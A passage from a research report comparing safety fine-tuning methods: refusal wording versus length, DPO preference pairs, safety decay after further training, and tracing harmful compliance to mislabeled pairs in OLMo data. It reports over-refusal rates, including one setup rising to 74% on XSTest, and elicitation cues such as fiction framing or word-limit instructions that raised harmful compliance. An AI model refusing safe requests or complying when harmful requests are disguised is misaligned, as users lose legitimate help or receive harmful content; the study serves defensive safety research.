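Differences were easier to detect on four harder benchmarks, which include disguised requests. Average compliance was 21% after training on refusal sentences, 16% after full explanations and 17% after both together. The two longer versions did better, which could be due to their length or to the explanation. Kim and Kim didn't test the one-sentence explanation on these benchmarks, so their results can't separate the two causes.

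### Applying the results to preference pairs

Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, which makes one given response to each prompt more likely. The data has no rejected responses, so it has no length gap and no label for a length-only rule to predict. A model can learn to write briefly from this data, but not that the shorter of two responses is better.

The effects of wording are more likely to carry over to DPO, since it also raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one. They may be weaker in DPO because a long harmful answer can contribute most of the margin.

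A developer who matches lengths by replacing plain refusals with longer ones may also change the wording. If the longer refusals keep the stock opening, over-refusal may stay as high as before. If they drop it, over-refusal may fall because of the new wording, and the developer could wrongly attribute the drop to the smaller length gap. A refusal with a one-sentence reason would be a useful control, because it changes the wording but leaves the length gap almost the same.

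### Fixed refusals and further training

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* studies how well safety training survives later training on unrelated data, comparing fixed refusal sentences with longer responses that explain why the particular request is harmful.

One experiment tracked how closely a model's output matched its training responses. The model learned a fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence equally quickly, reproducing either one almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on harmful prompts it had not seen. It didn't reproduce the prompt-specific responses word for word. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a model can match a fixed sentence on a new prompt without using the prompt's content.

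For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned three base models on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses and 9,000 harmless instructions. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of AdvBench responses with a harm score of at least 3 out of 5.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before further training | Fixed refusals, after | Prompt-specific responses, before | Prompt-specific responses, after |
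|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer with prompt-specific responses than with fixed refusals, by 16 to 19 percentage points, but much of that advantage existed before the further training. During that training, Llama's harmful share rose by 26 points with prompt-specific responses and 38 with fixed refusals. Mistral's rose by similar amounts with both, and Qwen's rose slightly more with prompt-specific responses. Only Llama's results therefore clearly support the claim that prompt-specific responses make safety more durable.

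Training on math problems gave a similar result for Llama. After three passes through 7,473 grade-school problems, the model trained on fixed refusals refused 16.2% of AdvBench prompts, down from 60.6%. The model trained on prompt-specific responses refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%. The final 18-point difference is well outside the margin of error for 520 prompts, although repeating the training could give a different figure.

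The prompt-specific responses were both longer and more closely tied to the request, and the researchers say they did not isolate the effect of either property. For four harmful prompts, they measured the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly a training response changes the model's weights. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for prompt-specific responses. The large difference between the last two suggests that a generic explanation doesn't have the same effect as one written for the request. But the measurement covers only the model's output layer, and the researchers don't give the length of the fixed explanation.

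Kim and Kim tested this kind of grounding more directly by making small edits to the explanations. One version named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, and the other replaced it with a phrase such as "this kind of behavior". Average over-refusal on XSTest was 23% with the action named and 36% without. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was also higher with the action named, at 6% compared with 3%. They did not test how well the effects of either version lasted after further training.

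The two studies' results on over-refusal conflict. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the Llama model refused 9.2% of safe XSTest prompts after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on prompt-specific responses, so fixed refusals did not visibly increase over-refusal. That study's training data had nine harmless examples for every safety example, compared with four in Kim and Kim's data, and its judge, unlike Kim and Kim's, had no rule that a disclaimer counts as a refusal. Either difference could explain the conflict.

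The researchers also ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared the dataset's own pairs with self-generated pairs, whose responses other models had scored for helpfulness and harm. Self-generated pairs lowered the share of harmful responses from 66.3% to 58.1% for an Alpaca model and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna. For Mistral, the share was below 0.2% with either kind of pair. After further training on harmless instructions, the self-generated pairs did better by 2 to 4 points for all three models.

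This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that self-generated pairs produce safer models. It can't show whether length contributed, because the selection rule favored helpful safe responses over terse refusals and the researchers didn't match response lengths.

### Prompt length in *Safety for Whom?*

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. To avoid having too many short requests in the training data, they assigned each prompt a target length, from 2–4 words to more than 15. This controlled the length of the prompts, not the responses, so it differs from the length matching discussed in this report.

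The control therefore appears to apply to the prompts, not the responses. The model trained on length-controlled prompts refused more often at every prompt length than one trained on natural-length prompts, and the difference was largest for prompts of two to eight words. This suggests that training data should include short harmful requests, though the researchers also generated the two sets of prompts differently. Like Kim and Kim's experiment, this one used supervised fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence about the length gap.

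To reduce over-refusal, the researchers also added about 5,000 prompts with helpful responses and compared two sources for those responses. When the responses came from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2% of safe XSTest prompts. When the model being trained wrote the responses to a nearly identical set of prompts, it refused 5.2%, and the rate of unsafe responses rose modestly. The researchers had checked that the self-generated responses complied but hadn't checked the outside ones, so the source may not be the only cause of the difference.

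One version of the refusal training reduced unsafe responses from 26.3% to 0.14% on three general safety benchmarks, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

### Tracing harmful compliance to individual pairs

If matching lengths doesn't lower the ASR, the developer should next check whether the labels are right. A judge can read both responses to each harmful prompt and count the pairs in which the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. The signed length gap can help the developer decide which pairs to read first, because a chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one may be either a careful explanation or a set of instructions that was preferred to a refusal.

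*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found many such pairs in the data for OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with a harmful request if it came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It rarely complied without the extra instruction, and before DPO it almost always refused either way.

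To find the responsible pairs, they ran each response through the model as it was before DPO and averaged its internal activations over the response's tokens. Subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen one's gives a vector $v_d$ for each pair, which represents the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They built a second vector, $v_b$, from the difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts that triggered the unwanted behavior. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely the two directions agree:

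$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}.$$

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. The response that GPT-4o scored highest had automatically become the chosen one. To test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 of them, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts.

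| Change to the training data | Harmful responses | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 6.8% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% | 8.8% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 9.2% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% | 10.8% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 11.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs lowered the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping their labels lowered it by 78%. The random controls show that the choice of pairs mattered, though swapping 30,000 random labels still lowered the rate by about a third. Swapping also reduced accuracy on grade-school math from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the pairs were random or top-ranked. Removing pairs caused no such drop, so it's the safer first step for a developer.

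A simpler method worked better than the activation method when the developers could change only a few pairs. It ranked pairs by how much more toxic a judge model found the chosen response than the rejected one. Removing the top 3,000 lowered the harmful rate to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the activation method with the same number of pairs. The activation method did better at larger numbers and cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the judge.

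Xiao and Aranguri also traced the problem to particular source models. OLMo 2's preference data contains responses from 20 models, and a few of them supplied an unusually large share of the top-ranked chosen responses. Removing every pair from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a variant of the ranking. They don't report a control that removed four other models.

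The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes a similar finding for Olmo 3. Preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced part of the increase to pairs in Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset, whose chosen responses encouraged compliance. Goodfire tested changes to those pairs, but Ai2 doesn't give the size of the effect. Aranguri also works at Goodfire, so this finding isn't fully independent support for the OLMo 2 result.

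Olmo 3's length filter apparently didn't cover the safety subset, so it probably would not have removed these pairs if they were there. A filter that did cover them might remove many, because instructions are often much longer than the refusals they were preferred to. The ASR could then fall after length matching even if the model had never used length as a cue. Harmful answers written to a 50-word limit could pass the same filter. Checking the labels before matching the lengths would avoid mistaking the effect of removing these pairs for an effect of length.

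### Always using the same two models

Even with correct labels, a model can learn to recognize who wrote a response. Some developers save the cost of a judge by using a larger model for every chosen response and a smaller one for every rejected response, as the Olmo 3 team did for part of its data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this creates cues unrelated to quality. Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. If the models write independently, the best rule based on that feature alone has an accuracy of

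$$A_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

Length can also distinguish the two models' responses. If 80% of the larger model's responses exceed 100 tokens and 30% of the smaller model's do, picking the response over 100 tokens, with ties decided by chance, identifies the larger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this figure. Matching the lengths removes this cue but leaves any difference in formatting or common phrases.

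Using more models helps if the model that shows a feature more often produces the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others. Differences in that feature then tend to cancel out, unless it is related to quality. In safety data, short length is often related to quality because many safe responses are plain refusals. A larger pool of models would therefore probably weaken cues such as formatting but leave part of the length gap.

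To measure the effect on training, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four tests of instruction following, truthfulness and math by 4.8 points. Data from single model pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. They trained with length-normalized DPO, so giving the two responses equal weight did not solve the problem.

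A judge also chose the better response in the original dataset, while the larger model's response was always labeled as better in the new data, so removing the judge could explain some of the difference. Adding responses from more models without a judge recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested, which is evidence that variety helps separately. The experiments measured general ability, not attack success.

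### Agreement with the length-matching experiment

These results mostly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that length isn't the main cause, but none comes from a repeat of their test. Kim and Kim provide the clearest support because they varied content and length separately, keeping the other nearly constant, but that support concerns over-refusal. Their results on the harder benchmarks don't rule out an effect of length on attack success.

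The attribution work makes it more plausible that Wang and colleagues' mixed pairs performed poorly because their labels were unchecked. They could test this by having a judge read both responses in each pair. The formula above also fits their own explanation, which is based on linear separability, because the two responses in a mixed pair usually come from different models.

The results from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* are compatible with either view, since the safer responses were both longer and more specific. A better test would pair the same harmful answers with each of Kim and Kim's four kinds of safe response, train a separate model on each set with DPO, and attack the models. Against a 1,000-character harmful answer, the refusal sentence and the one-sentence explanation would have length gaps of −911 and −902 characters, so a large difference in ASR between them would have to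 come from content. The full explanation would reduce the gap to −639 characters, and comparing it with the one-sentence version would show the combined effect of the extra length and detail on ASR.
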